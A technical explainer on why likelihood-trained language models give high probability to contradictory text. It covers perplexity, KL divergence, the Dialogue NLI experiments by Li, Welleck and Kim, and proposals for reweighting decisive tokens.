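# Why likelihood-trained language models give high probability to contradictory text

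## How likelihood training works and what perplexity measures

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every word that could come next. Developers build one by maximum likelihood training, which means adjusting the model until a large collection of human writing gets as high a probability as possible. Such models write fluently, but in 2019 and 2020 researchers working on dialogue found that they can also give high probability to text that contradicts itself. *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* (Li, Roller and colleagues, 2019) showed this in GPT-2, a language model from OpenAI. Researchers still disagree about the cause, and much of the disagreement is about what the training optimises and what the resulting probabilities mean.

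### Tokens and the probability of a text

A language model predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Common English words are mostly single tokens, while words in other languages are split into smaller pieces. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, count 27 tokens in the twelve-word German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities sum to one.

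The chain rule of probability turns these next-token probabilities into the probability of a whole text. Take the probability of the first token, multiply by the probability of the second given the first, then by that of the third given the first two, and carry on to the end:

P(y₁ … yₙ) = P(y₁) × P(y₂ | y₁) × … × P(yₙ | y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, calculate the probability of a sentence using a model that looks only one word back and that learned from questions about restaurants in Berkeley. The sentence "I want English food" gets 0.25 × 0.33 × 0.0011 × 0.5 × 0.68, or about 0.000031. The smallest factor, 0.0011, is the probability of "English" after "want". "Chinese" in the same place gets 0.0065, roughly six times as much. Both sentences are good English, but people in Berkeley asked for Chinese food more often.

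Because such products shrink quickly, researchers usually work with logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum. The unit for natural logarithms is the nat, and the restaurant sentence has a log-probability of about −10.4 nats.

Predicting one token at a time does not, in principle, limit a model to short-range patterns. Welleck (2021) points out in *Order and Learning in Sequential Neural Structured Prediction* that the chain rule assumes no independence between tokens, so a model that predicts each token from all the tokens before it can match any distribution over texts, given unlimited parameters and data. This does not establish what a model of finite size learns in practice.

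### The likelihood loss

Training needs a number to push down, and that number is the loss. For dialogue, Li and colleagues write x for the context (the earlier turns, perhaps with a few sentences describing the speaker) and y for the reply that a person actually gave. With q for the model's probabilities, the loss on one example is

L = − Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

A token the model gave probability 0.8 adds 0.22 nats to the sum, and a token at 0.1 adds 2.30. Training changes the model's weights in small steps that reduce this sum. Only the tokens the person wrote appear in the formula. Other possible replies affect it only indirectly, because probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of one continuation lowers the total left for the rest. During training, the model predicts each token from the human's preceding tokens, not from its own earlier output.

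Suppose now that p is the distribution of the data, meaning the frequencies with which people really produce each text. The average loss over that data is the sum of −p(y) log q(y) over all texts y. Adding and subtracting log p(y) inside the sum splits it in two:

average loss = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y) / q(y)]

H(p) is the entropy of the data, the unpredictability that remains even for a perfect predictor. It does not depend on q, so training can reduce only the KL divergence from data to model, which is the average number of extra nats of loss from predicting with q when the truth is p. Minimizing the loss therefore also minimizes the divergence. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) relates the divergence to file length by using a model to compress text. The compressed files need on average at most the entropy plus the divergence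 plus 2 bits (with logarithms to base 2), so a worse model means longer files.

If 70 percent of people answer yes to "Do you have a pet?" and 30 percent answer no, a model that assigns probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has the lowest possible average loss, 0.61 nats, which is exactly the entropy. A model that assigns 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.76 nats, and the difference of 0.15 nats is the divergence. The loss is lowest when the model matches the proportions of answers, so likelihood training does not favor the majority answer beyond its share.

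The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are equal (*Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, 2023). With unlimited data, unlimited capacity and successful optimisation, the model would therefore reproduce the data distribution. It would give a contradictory reply a probability equal to that reply's share of people's replies in the same context. Matching the data distribution is a different goal from avoiding errors. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes a degenerate model that answers "I don't know" to everything. Such a model makes no false statements, but it is useless as an estimate of what people write.

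When a model falls short of that ideal, the direction of the divergence matters. Each term is weighted by p(y), so the divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to a text people do write. If the model wastes 1 percent of its probability on texts nobody writes, and is otherwise perfect, the divergence is only about 0.01 nats per text. Most long contexts also occur once in the data or never, so the model cannot learn the right proportions for them directly. It has to extrapolate from similar contexts, and the formula does not guarantee that it will do so logically.

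### Perplexity

Long texts have lower probabilities than short ones simply because they multiply more factors. Perplexity corrects for length. It is the exponential of the average loss per token, or equivalently the inverse of the text's probability with the n-th root taken:

perplexity = exp(L / n) = P(y₁ … yₙ)^(−1/n)

Take a text of four tokens:

| Token | Probability | Loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
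| 1 | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| Whole text | 0.01 | 4.61 |

The average loss is 1.15 nats, and its exponential, the perplexity, is 3.16, which is also the fourth root of 1/0.01. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among a little over three equally likely tokens at each step. Lower perplexity means the model gave the tokens higher probability on average, and the minimum is 1, reached when the model gives every token probability 1.

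Perplexity depends on both a text and a model, so it can be used to compare models on the same text or to compare texts under the same model. Jurafsky and Martin compared three simple models, trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. Perplexity was 962 for the model that used no context, 170 for the one that used the previous word, and 109 for the one that used the previous two. Comparing a consistent reply with a contradictory one is the second use, and perplexity's success at ranking models is not enough to show that it ranks texts well.

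Perplexities are comparable only between models that share a vocabulary, and Jurafsky and Martin warn that lower perplexity usually goes with better performance on a task but does not ensure it. Perplexity also averages over tokens, so a single improbable token affects it less in a longer text. Making one token ten times less probable raises the perplexity of the four-token text from 3.16 to 5.62, but it raises the perplexity of a forty-token text with the same starting value only to 3.35. A contradiction can depend on a single "not", which will have very little effect on the perplexity of a long enough text.

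### Decoding, base models and post-training

A trained model gives only probabilities, so a decoding procedure has to turn them into text. Greedy search takes the most probable token at each step. Because it never looks ahead, it can miss the mode, which is the most probable complete output. Beam search keeps several partial texts at once, extends each of them, retains the best few, and finally returns the highest-scoring finished text. With a beam size of one, it is the same as greedy search.

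Sampling draws each token at random in proportion to its probability, so over many draws the outputs follow the model's distribution. In practice people often adjust this distribution, either by dropping all but the most probable tokens or by changing a setting called temperature, which sharpens or flattens the probabilities. In an example from *Large Language Models*, an earlier draft chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the most likely token from 0.44 to 0.59, and a temperature of 0.1 raises it to 0.95.

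The decoding procedure can affect the output as much as the model does. Welleck constructs two tiny models with a vocabulary of A, B and an end marker. They have identical perplexity on the same two-line dataset, but greedy search produces "B" from one and "A" from the other, so perplexity on a dataset does not determine what a model will write. In the model that yields "A", the mode (the most probable text) is the empty text, with probability 0.3 against 0.2 for "A". Researchers have found a similar problem in real systems.

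A base model has had only the training described so far. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate its limits with an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and instead produced a similar request about the theory of gravity. This output does not answer the request, but it is a reasonable guess at the next line of a list of exercises. Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually begins with instruction tuning, which applies the same likelihood loss to example responses. Developers then use preference training, which raises the probability of responses that people or other models chose and lowers that of the ones they rejected, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. After these two later stages, the model's probabilities are no longer simply estimates of how often people write something, so a finding about base models may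 not apply to assistants, or vice versa.

### Five properties of a text

Much of the confusion about contradictory text comes from failing to distinguish whether a text is probable, fluent, plausible, consistent with what came before, or true. The model directly computes only the text's probability.

Even fluency, in the narrow sense of grammaticality, differs from probability. The linguist Noam Chomsky's sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical but was highly improbable when he coined it. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) explain this difference by treating a sentence's probability as the joint result of how likely its message is and how well it follows the grammar. A likely message can therefore outweigh a grammatical error. For example, GPT-2 gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability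 than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people rarely write about several moons. To isolate the grammar, Hu, Wilcox and colleagues use minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ only in the feature under test, so the message stays nearly constant.

A sentence is plausible to the extent that it fits what readers know about the world. Probability tracks plausibility fairly well. *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (Kauf, 2024) found that log-probabilities measure plausibility more reliably than asking the model directly. Some evidence also suggests that models represent grammar and plausibility separately. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal states, to detect grammaticality. The probe detected grammaticality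 better than sentence probability did, but it was worse than probability at distinguishing grammatical sentences that differed only in plausibility.

Consistency differs from fluency and plausibility because it is a relation between parts of a text. Welleck gives the pair "i have a cat" and "i don't have pets". The second sentence is fluent and plausible, so a model may well give it high probability, but the two sentences can't both be true. Consistency also differs from truth, since a consistent story can be false throughout, and a model that stopped contradicting itself could still make false claims about the world. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) deals with that failure, in which models produce false statements that sound plausible.

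Researchers usually measure consistency by giving a pair of sentences one of three labels. The pair is an entailment if the second sentence follows from the first, a contradiction if the two cannot both be true, and neutral if the first doesn't settle whether the second is true. After "I have a cat", the sentence "I have a pet" is an entailment, "I work as a nurse" is neutral and "I don't have pets" is a contradiction. The labels assume that both sentences are about the same person at the same time, since two different people could say these things without conflict. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) made this scheme practical on a large scale with 570,000 labelled pairs, which people wrote in a task based on image captions.

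A coherent text must not contradict itself, and its parts must also connect. A remark about nursing in response to a question about cats counts as neutral under the labels, but it is an odd reply. Li and colleagues count both entailing and neutral replies as coherent, so they use the word to mean consistent.

There are four competing explanations for why models trained this way give high probability to contradictory text. The first is that the training objective raises the probability of what people wrote and has no separate penalty for contradiction. The second is that people make mistakes and contradict themselves, so a model that imitates their writing accurately has to give such text some probability. The third is that the problem comes from decoding, because searching for the most probable output finds texts unlike those the model produces when sampled. The fourth is that likelihood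 training does teach consistency, and the early results came from weak models and poor measurement.

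## The dialogue experiments in which contradictions scored well

All four explanations have to account for the same results, which come from chatbot research between late 2018 and 2020. Researchers already knew that neural chatbots gave inconsistent accounts of themselves. Welleck cites an early system that answered "what is your job?" with "i'm a lawyer" and then "what do you do?" with "i'm a doctor". Anecdotes like this show that contradictions happen, but measuring how often a model scores them highly takes a large set of labelled examples.

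### How Dialogue NLI was built

In *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018) made such a set from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which pairs of people play characters and get to know each other. Each character has a persona, which is a few sentences, such as "i have a dog" or "i like sushi", that the speaker should not contradict.

Crowdworkers did not label pairs of sentences directly. They reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, which consists of two entities and the relation between them, so that "I have a pet dog" became (i, have_pet, dog). A program then attached the same triple to lines of dialogue from speakers who had that sentence in their persona, if the line contained the last item of the triple or closely resembled the sentence in wording. Rules about the triples then supplied the labels:

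| Rule | First sentence | Second sentence | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same triple | "i love the early mornings" | "i like getting up bright and early" | entailment |
| First sentence has no triple | "how are you today?" | "i drink espresso" | neutral |
| Two facts from one persona | "i love spain so much" | "i think i will retire in a few years" | neutral |
| Unrelated relations | "my vehicle is older model car" | "i have pets" | neutral |
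| Opposed relations | "canines make me shake with fear" | "i love dogs but hate cats" | contradiction |
| Different entity | "height is missing from my stature" | "i am 7 foot tall" | contradiction |
| Different number | "i have a brother and 3 sisters" | "i have a brother and four sisters" | contradiction |

This produced Dialogue NLI, a dataset of about 310,000 pairs for training and 16,500 for testing. *MoCoRP* (2025) still lists it, along with a later contradiction dataset called DECODE, among the resources for making chatbots consistent.

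Welleck and colleagues define contradiction broadly, as any two sentences that the same person would be unlikely to say, so "i'm a lawyer" contradicts "i'm a doctor" even though someone could be both. Their rules also mislabel some pairs. Three annotators looked at each test pair, and at least two of them agreed with the label for only 12,376 of the 16,500 pairs (75%). For contradictions, they agreed on 4,041 of 5,700 (71%). Li and colleagues, who used the dataset next, list 5,500 contradicting pairs in their test set, so some of the contradictions they scored must be pairs that annotators had not confirmed.

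Welleck and colleagues first used the labels to test a retrieval model, which ranks ready-made replies instead of predicting tokens. For each dialogue it ranked 31 candidates: the reply a person had given, ten that entailed the persona, ten that contradicted it and ten random ones. Random ranking would put a contradiction first 32 percent of the time. The model ranked one first in 32.5 percent of dialogues about what the speaker has, 17.6 percent of those about likes and 8.0 percent of those about personal attributes. People who chatted with the model rated it contradictory about as often as consistent (25 and 27 percent). Models that do not predict text token by token can therefore also rank contradictions highly, which is evidence against blaming the next-token loss alone.

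### The scoring test

Li and colleagues' paper includes contradictory completions from the 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2, but only as illustrations. For the measurements, the researchers trained a dialogue model on about 2.2 billion Reddit examples to predict each comment from the thread above it. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further on a smaller dataset) on the version of Persona-Chat from a 2018 competition called ConvAI2. Both stages used the ordinary likelihood loss. The finished model had a perplexity of 11.4 on human replies in ConvAI2, in line with the best systems of the time.

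For the simpler of their two tests, they gave the model the first sentence of a Dialogue NLI pair (the premise) as its context and computed the perplexity of the second sentence as a reply. They split the entailing pairs in two. "Entailing" pairs had appeared together in a real dialogue, while "triple-entailing" pairs matched only through a shared triple, which makes them noisier. They also ran head-to-head comparisons between a contradicting reply and a non-contradicting one, counting the reply with the lower perplexity as the model's selection. The second test was the same except that the context was a whole persona and dialogue history. The fine-tuned model scored as follows:

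| Reply | Perplexity, one-sentence context | Beat the contradiction | Perplexity, full dialogue | Beat the contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailing | 8.54 | 72% | not tested | not tested |
| Triple-entailing | 17.5 | 41% | 23.3 | 66.5% |
| Neutral | 36.7 | 18% | 45.1 | 36.8% |
| Contradicting | 12.5 | | 35.9 | |

Random guessing would score 50 percent in every comparison. With a one-sentence context, the model scored above 50 percent only for entailing replies. It gave contradictions a higher average log-probability than triple-entailing replies, by about 0.34 nats per token, and than neutral replies, by about 1.08. Contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5, only slightly higher than that of the human replies in ConvAI2, though this comparison is rough because the contexts differ.

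The model did better on the full dialogues. Contradicting replies had higher perplexity than triple-entailing ones in two thirds of the comparisons, and their log-perplexity was higher by about 0.43 nats per token. But they still usually had lower perplexity than neutral replies.

Li and colleagues also scored the model before fine-tuning, when it had been trained only on Reddit. Fine-tuning cut its perplexity on ConvAI2 from 18.3 to 11.4, but barely changed how well it separated consistent from contradictory replies in the one-sentence comparisons (73, 43 and 18 percent before, 72, 41 and 18 percent after). With full dialogues, fine-tuning raised the score on triple-entailing replies from 48.6 to 66.5 percent. One plausible reason is that a model trained only on Reddit has never seen a persona at the top of a conversation and has not learned to treat it as a description of the next speaker.

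### "I love running"

A reply can have low perplexity because the premise makes it likely or because people say it a lot anyway. With q for the model's probabilities, x for the premise and y for the reply, the log-probability splits into two parts:

log q(y | x) = log q(y) + log [q(y | x) / q(y)]

The first part of a reply's log-probability reflects how common the reply is in general, and the second reflects how much the premise raises or lowers its probability. Only the second part relates to consistency, but ranking by perplexity uses the sum of both.

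One of Li and colleagues' examples makes it possible to pull the two apart. The premise is "Yes, I love watching baseball and basketball. I do not like running though." They also scored the same replies after a version without the "not", in which the speaker does like running:

| Reply | Perplexity after "I do not like running" | Perplexity after "I do like running" | Change in nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
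| "I love running" | 25.5 | 26.2 | +0.03 |
| "I despise running" | 29.9 | 42.8 | +0.36 |

"I love running" has the lower perplexity after both premises, so the model fails on the first, where that sentence is the contradiction, and passes on the second, where it is the consistent reply. A model that ignored the premise and always favored the more common sentence would get the same score, one right and one wrong.

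In the last column, the reply's general frequency cancels out because the reply is the same in each row, leaving only the effect of the "not". "I despise running" becomes less probable by about 0.36 nats per token when the speaker likes running, as it should. "I love running" hardly changes, and the small change is in the wrong direction. If each reply is four tokens long, counting the full stop, the odds in favor of "love" over "despise" are about 7 to 1 after the speaker says they like running and about 2 to 1 after they say they don't. So the premise did affect the model's probabilities, but not enough to overcome the higher probability that "I love running" had to begin with.

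This is a single example that Li and colleagues chose as an illustration, so it can't show how large the effect of a premise usually is. It does show that a model can rank responses wrongly and still be somewhat sensitive to the contradiction. The percentage of comparisons a model gets right can't distinguish a model that is insensitive to the premise from one whose sensitivity is too weak to correct the ranking.

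The model also only scored replies that Li and colleagues supplied, and generated none itself. Again assuming four tokens, a perplexity of 25.5 gives "I love running" a probability of about 1 in 420,000 after the premise it contradicts, compared with 1 in 800,000 for "I despise running". Someone sampling replies from the model would almost never see either exact sentence. Other wordings of the same contradiction would add to its total probability, but the test does not estimate how often the model would contradict itself in conversation.

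### Off-topic replies and unmarked speakers

The 18 percent figure for neutral replies is the most striking result, but it is also the weakest evidence. A neutral reply in Dialogue NLI is often a change of subject. In more than half of the neutral pairs in Welleck and colleagues' test set, the first sentence has no triple, as when "how are you today?" is followed by "i drink espresso". People rarely answer that way, so a good model of human conversation should give the reply a low probability. A contradiction is at least about the right topic. If people contradict a premise more often than they abruptly change the subject, likelihood training should lead a model to give the contradiction more probability.

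Triple-entailing replies make a fairer comparison because they express the same fact as the premise, so the 41 percent figure for them is harder to explain away. But many of these pairs combine sentences from different conversations, and one may not follow naturally from the other. The best evidence comes from pairs with nearly the same topic and length, such as those that contrast "love" with "despise". Li and colleagues print only three sets of these, but later researchers ran controlled tests with many more.

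The labels assume that one person says both sentences, but both of the model's training sets consist of conversations, where the reply to a line of dialogue usually comes from someone else. A bare pair of sentences doesn't show that they have the same speaker, so when the premise is a line of dialogue, the model may reasonably treat the second sentence as the other person's reply. Dialogue NLI also uses persona sentences, and for those a single speaker is the more natural reading, at least for the fine-tuned model.

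The full-dialogue test doesn't have this problem, because Li and colleagues matched each reply to the persona or to earlier turns by the same speaker. The model also did better on triple-entailing replies in this test. The two tests differ in other ways, most obviously in how much context the model gets, so the improvement doesn't prove that confusion about speakers caused the poor results in the shorter test. But I expect the confusion explains some of them, and the full-dialogue figures are safer to rely on.

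### Word overlap

Li and colleagues believe that contradicting replies score well because they share many words with the premise and the model cannot detect incoherence. They did not run an experiment that varied the word overlap while holding the rest fixed.

Some of their examples fit it well. In one, a speaker mentions that 12 years of working in real estate took up a lot of time. The contradicting reply repeats the remark almost word for word but changes the number to 15, and its perplexity is 3.1. A consistent reply that rewords the same fact has a perplexity of 3.9. Copying makes nearly every token easy to predict, and the one token that creates the contradiction has little weight in the average. The dataset contains many such near-copies because the number rule makes a contradiction by replacing the number in a sentence. That rule produced 1,000 of the 5,700 contradictions in Welleck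 and colleagues' test set.

The same paper has separate evidence that likelihood-trained models lean towards copying. Li and colleagues trained one to write long answers to questions and measured what share of the short word sequences in its answers already appeared in the context. The share was about 11 percent, compared with 1 percent for answers written by people. They generated the model's answers with beam search, so decoding may account for part of the difference.

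Overlap could also raise the probability of "I love running", since the premise contains both "love" and "running" but not "despise". It cannot explain why removing "not" from the premise made "I despise running" less probable, because the overlap between the two sentences stayed the same. In that example at least, the model's probabilities responded to negation, so "inability" is slightly too strong.

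### A second test, with three other models

The 13 trained models that Li and colleagues released come from their work on repetition and word frequency, not from the contradiction tests. Independent evidence comes from Kim, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Will I Sound Like Me?*, who took three of the best persona-based chatbots of the time and used perplexity to rank 31 candidate replies in each of 542 dialogues from the Dialogue NLI evaluation set. The table gives the percentage of dialogues in which each kind of reply came first, with the neutral share worked out as the remainder:

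| Model | Actual human reply | Entailing | Neutral | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlSeq2Seq | 7.9 | 27.9 | 17.9 | 46.3 |
| TransferTransfo | 11.1 | 26.4 | 16.0 | 46.5 |
| Blender | 18.8 | 27.3 | 11.5 | 42.4 |
| Random choice | 3.2 | 32.3 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

All three models ranked a contradiction first more often than expected by chance, and an entailing reply first less often than expected by chance. They did so with the persona in the context, so the result is unlikely to be specific to one model or to Li and colleagues' one-sentence format. Blender ranked the actual human reply first more than twice as often as ControlSeq2Seq did, but it ranked a contradiction first only about four percentage points less often.

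Kim and colleagues also found that the top-ranked contradictions shared slightly more wording with the persona than the top-ranked entailing replies did (16.3 against 15.3 on a standard overlap score) and were slightly less similar to it in meaning (6.6 against 7.1 on a semantic similarity score). Both differences are in the direction Li and colleagues' explanation predicts, but they are small.

They then compared individual words and found that those that created a contradiction had an average perplexity of 106.7, while the corresponding words in the human replies had 280.1. In their example, the persona describes a blonde girl with short hair. The human reply says that her hair is really short and blonde, and "blonde" had a perplexity of 461.60, or a probability of about 0.2 percent. The contradicting reply asks about the other person's hair color and adds "Mine is brown", where "brown"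 had a perplexity of 17.25, or a probability of almost 6 percent. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models behave more like plain language models than models that take the persona into account.

The example supports that less firmly than it seems to. "Mine is" comes straight after a question about hair color, so the next word is almost certain to be a color. "It is", after a remark about short hair, could lead to many other adjectives. According to the printed figures, the color word also did not decide the ranking. Over the nine tokens listed for each reply, the human reply has a perplexity of about 12 and the contradiction about 4.6. If "blonde" had been as easy to predict as "brown", the human reply's perplexity would have fallen only to about 8.4. The color word accounts for a little over a third of the contradiction's advantage, and the words before it account for the rest.

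Kim and colleagues' remedy gives a better idea of what the models had picked up from the persona. They left the dialogue models as they were and changed how they scored each token:

new score(u) ∝ q(u | persona) × L(persona | u)^α

Here u is the next token and q is the original model's probability for it. L is the probability that an imaginary listener would assign to the correct persona, out of three, after hearing u. The listener is a calculation that compares the model's probabilities for u and the tokens so far under each of the three personas. The exponent α sets how much L counts. A word gains an advantage from L if it is more likely under the correct persona than under the others, but not if it is equally common under all three. This resembles the running example's separation of how common a sentence is from how far the context shifts its probability.

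Contradictions ranked first in 30 to 34 percent of dialogues when the two other personas were chosen at random, down from 42 to 47 percent. When a separately trained component chose more useful personas, the share fell to 24.5 percent for ControlSeq2Seq and just under 20 percent for the other two models. The models' probabilities therefore already contained information about the persona that ranking by perplexity alone had obscured. The new scores predicted human replies slightly less well, with Blender's perplexity on Persona-Chat rising from 12.0 to 13.2.

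## The view that the training objective is at fault

The likelihood loss gives consistency no special weight, which may be why the persona had too little influence on how Kim and colleagues' chatbots ranked replies. Li and colleagues blame likelihood training for several chatbot failings. Their remedy, unlikelihood training, adds a loss term that lowers the probability of text marked as bad. More generally, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that maximum likelihood does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the wrong choice of synonym.

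Li and colleagues call the objective faulty because their chatbot failed to match simple statistics of its training data, but an appendix to their paper shows that the search for probable replies distorted the word frequencies. The most common words make up 40 percent of what people write in ConvAI2 but made up 49.1 percent of the chatbot's replies. The rarest words made up 6.8 percent, compared with 10 percent in the human text. When Li and colleagues sampled from the model's full distribution instead of searching, the shares were 39.4 and 10.1 percent, so the model had learned the human frequencies. A better argument against the objective starts from the fact that consistency depends on a few tokens.

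### Decisive tokens carry little weight

Suppose that one token in every 1,000 determines whether a text is consistent, that people always write the right one, and that the model gives the wrong one a probability of 0.3. The right token then has a probability of 0.7 and a loss of −ln 0.7, or 0.357 nats. Learning to make this choice perfectly would reduce the model's average loss by 0.000357 nats per token. If its perplexity is 20 afterwards, it was 20 × exp(0.000357) before, or about 20.007. Anyone watching the perplexity would miss the change, although the earlier model makes the wrong choice in 30 percent of sampled 1,000-token passages. Raising the probability of each of the other 999 tokens by less than 0.04 percent of its value would reduce the loss by just as much.

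Gwern Branwen's 2020 essay *Scaling hypothesis* gives similar figures for real sentences. In a sentence about Janelle eating ice cream because "he" or "she" likes sweet things, guessing the pronoun at random instead of always getting it right raises a model's loss by less than 0.02 bits per character (a bit is 0.69 nats). If a story describes someone as alive and ten sentences later as dead, the error raises the loss by less than a ten-thousandth of a bit per character.

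Stiennon and colleagues' complaint about synonyms is correct only where the model has their proportions wrong, because only there can training reduce the loss. Where three synonyms are equally common, even a perfect model gives the written one a probability of only a third, at a loss of 1.10 nats. That is three times the loss on the decisive token, but it is part of the entropy of the data. If a newspaper always writes "per cent" as two words and the model gives that spelling a probability of 70 percent, learning the spelling saves 0.357 nats per use, the same as learning the decisive choice. The newspaper also uses the phrase far more often than it mentions again that somebody has died.

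*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning via Selective Critical Token Fine-Tuning* (2025) tests whether a token is decisive by replacing it in a correct solution and checking whether the answer is still correct. Replacing "calculate" with "determine" keeps the answer correct, but replacing "consider" with "break" leads to a wrong one. According to the paper, only a small fraction of tokens are decisive, while the ordinary loss weights all tokens equally.

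The paper also gives the formula for how a training example changes the model. Each token has a score, which the model converts into a probability. The example pushes the written token's score up by one minus its probability, and every other token's score down by that token's own probability. A decisive token with a probability of 0.7 gets a push of 0.3, while a synonym with a probability of a third gets 0.67. Although the synonym gets the larger push, the pushes on synonyms cancel out over many examples because other writers choose other words. The pushes on a decisive token all go the same way, so they add up if the training data contains enough cases.

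Weak pressure of this kind should only delay learning. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) propose that networks acquire knowledge and skills in discrete chunks, starting with those that are useful most often. They show that this order would explain why loss falls along a smooth power law as models and datasets grow, and they confirm the prediction on toy datasets. On this account, models learn to keep track of who is dead late in training because it rarely matters. Branwen argues from the same arithmetic, but optimistically, that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and topic, it can reduce its loss further only by improving on cases that need memory and reasoning.

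Some researchers propose changing how much each token counts in the training loss. *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) weights each token by TF-IDF, a measure that is high for words that are frequent in one document and rare in most others. This would probably do little for contradictions, because "not" appears in nearly every long document and so gets almost no weight. *Probability-Entropy Calibration* (2026) is better suited to improving consistency. It lowers the weight where many continuations would do equally well, as with "essentially", "basically" and "roughly", and keeps it high where the model assigns most of the probability to a few options and a mistake would be critical.

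A similar idea works for measurement. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) uses LongPPL, a perplexity score computed only on tokens that a reference model predicts clearly better from the full text than from the nearby text alone. The researchers skip documents with fewer than ten such tokens, including some long ones, because the scores become unstable.

### Training shows only what people wrote

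Likelihood training gives the model no examples of text to avoid. *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) shows this by rewriting the loss as a form of reinforcement learning in which the token that appears in the training text gets a positive reward and every other token gets zero.

Suppose a person writes "I do not like running" and then "I despise running". Training on this example raises the probability of the second sentence after the first. It lowers the probability of "I love running" in the same way as that of "I work as a nurse" or "I prefer swimming", because the person wrote none of them. Nothing in the example shows that only "I love running" contradicts the first sentence. The exact context may never come up again, so the model has to learn the difference between these replies from other contexts.

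Surface features are a good guide in most of those contexts. People who stay on a topic reuse its words, so a model that raises the probability of "love" and "running" after a sentence containing both will usually lower its loss. Negation reverses a sentence's meaning but leaves most of its words in place, so a model needs many training examples where the "not" matters before tracking it lowers the loss more than simply favoring repeated words does. This fits Li and colleagues' example, in which removing the "not" hardly changed the probability of "I love running".

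Positive examples can still teach a language model what people avoid saying, because the model learns how often sentences occur, and a sentence's absence is evidence that it is rare. This differs from learning a strict rule, where correct examples alone don't show whether a missing sentence is forbidden or just hasn't come up. If 1,000 people say they have a cat and none of them goes on to deny having pets, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the probability of that denial is zero. To learn this, the model only has to treat the 1,000 contexts as similar, although their wording differs. One labelled contradiction could replace many positive examples, which is an argument for using labels, but it doesn't show that likelihood training must fail without them.

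### Missing text costs more than added text

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes a KL divergence that penalizes a model far more for giving too little probability to real text than for giving some to bad text. A model too weak to reliably separate consistent text from contradictory text can therefore get a lower loss by giving probability to both.

Imagine that a conversation asks twice whether the speaker has a pet. Half of the speakers say yes both times and half say no both times. A model that can't carry the first answer over to the second has to answer yes with some fixed probability each time:

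| Probability of "yes" each time | Contradictory conversations | Average loss in nats |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 18% | 2.41 |
| 0.99 | 2% | 4.62 |

The model's loss is lowest when half of its conversations are contradictory. Answering yes almost every time would make it consistent, but would give almost no probability to the half of speakers who have no pet. A model that could condition later answers on its first would have a loss of 0.69 nats and no contradictions. The asymmetry therefore causes contradictions only when the model is limited.

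*A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) shows the same effect by fitting a single bell-shaped distribution to data with separate clusters. Minimizing the KL divergence stretches the bell over all the clusters and over regions that contain no data. Minimizing either of two other distance measures produces a bell that fits one cluster well and does not cover the rest.

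They also report a more dramatic argument, due to van den Oord and Dambre. Take a good model g and a source of pure noise r, and mix them so that 99 percent of all samples are noise:

q(y) = 0.01 g(y) + 0.99 r(y)

The noise term is never negative, so q(y) is at least 0.01 g(y) for every text y. Taking logarithms gives

−ln q(y) ≤ −ln g(y) + ln 100

The mixture's loss on a document of any length is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than the good model's. Over 1,000 tokens, this raises a perplexity of 20 to at most 20.09, so a model can have an excellent loss and still produce garbage 99 times out of 100. Theis and colleagues discuss images, where the log-likelihoods of different models can differ by thousands of nats even for pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, so a penalty of 4.61 nats is easy to overlook.

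This would be alarming if chatbots wrote without a prompt. Given a prompt x, Bayes' rule updates the weight on the good model to

0.01 g(x) / [0.01 g(x) + 0.99 r(x)]

Suppose the noise picks evenly from 50,000 tokens and the good model has a perplexity of 20 on the prompt. Each prompt token is then on average 2,500 times more probable under the good model. After one such token the good model has 96 percent of the weight, and after two it has 99.998 percent. Theis and colleagues similarly point out that the mixture would classify images and fill in their missing parts about as well as the good model. The bound can explain bad unprompted samples, but not why a chatbot contradicts its persona after several turns of ordinary conversation.

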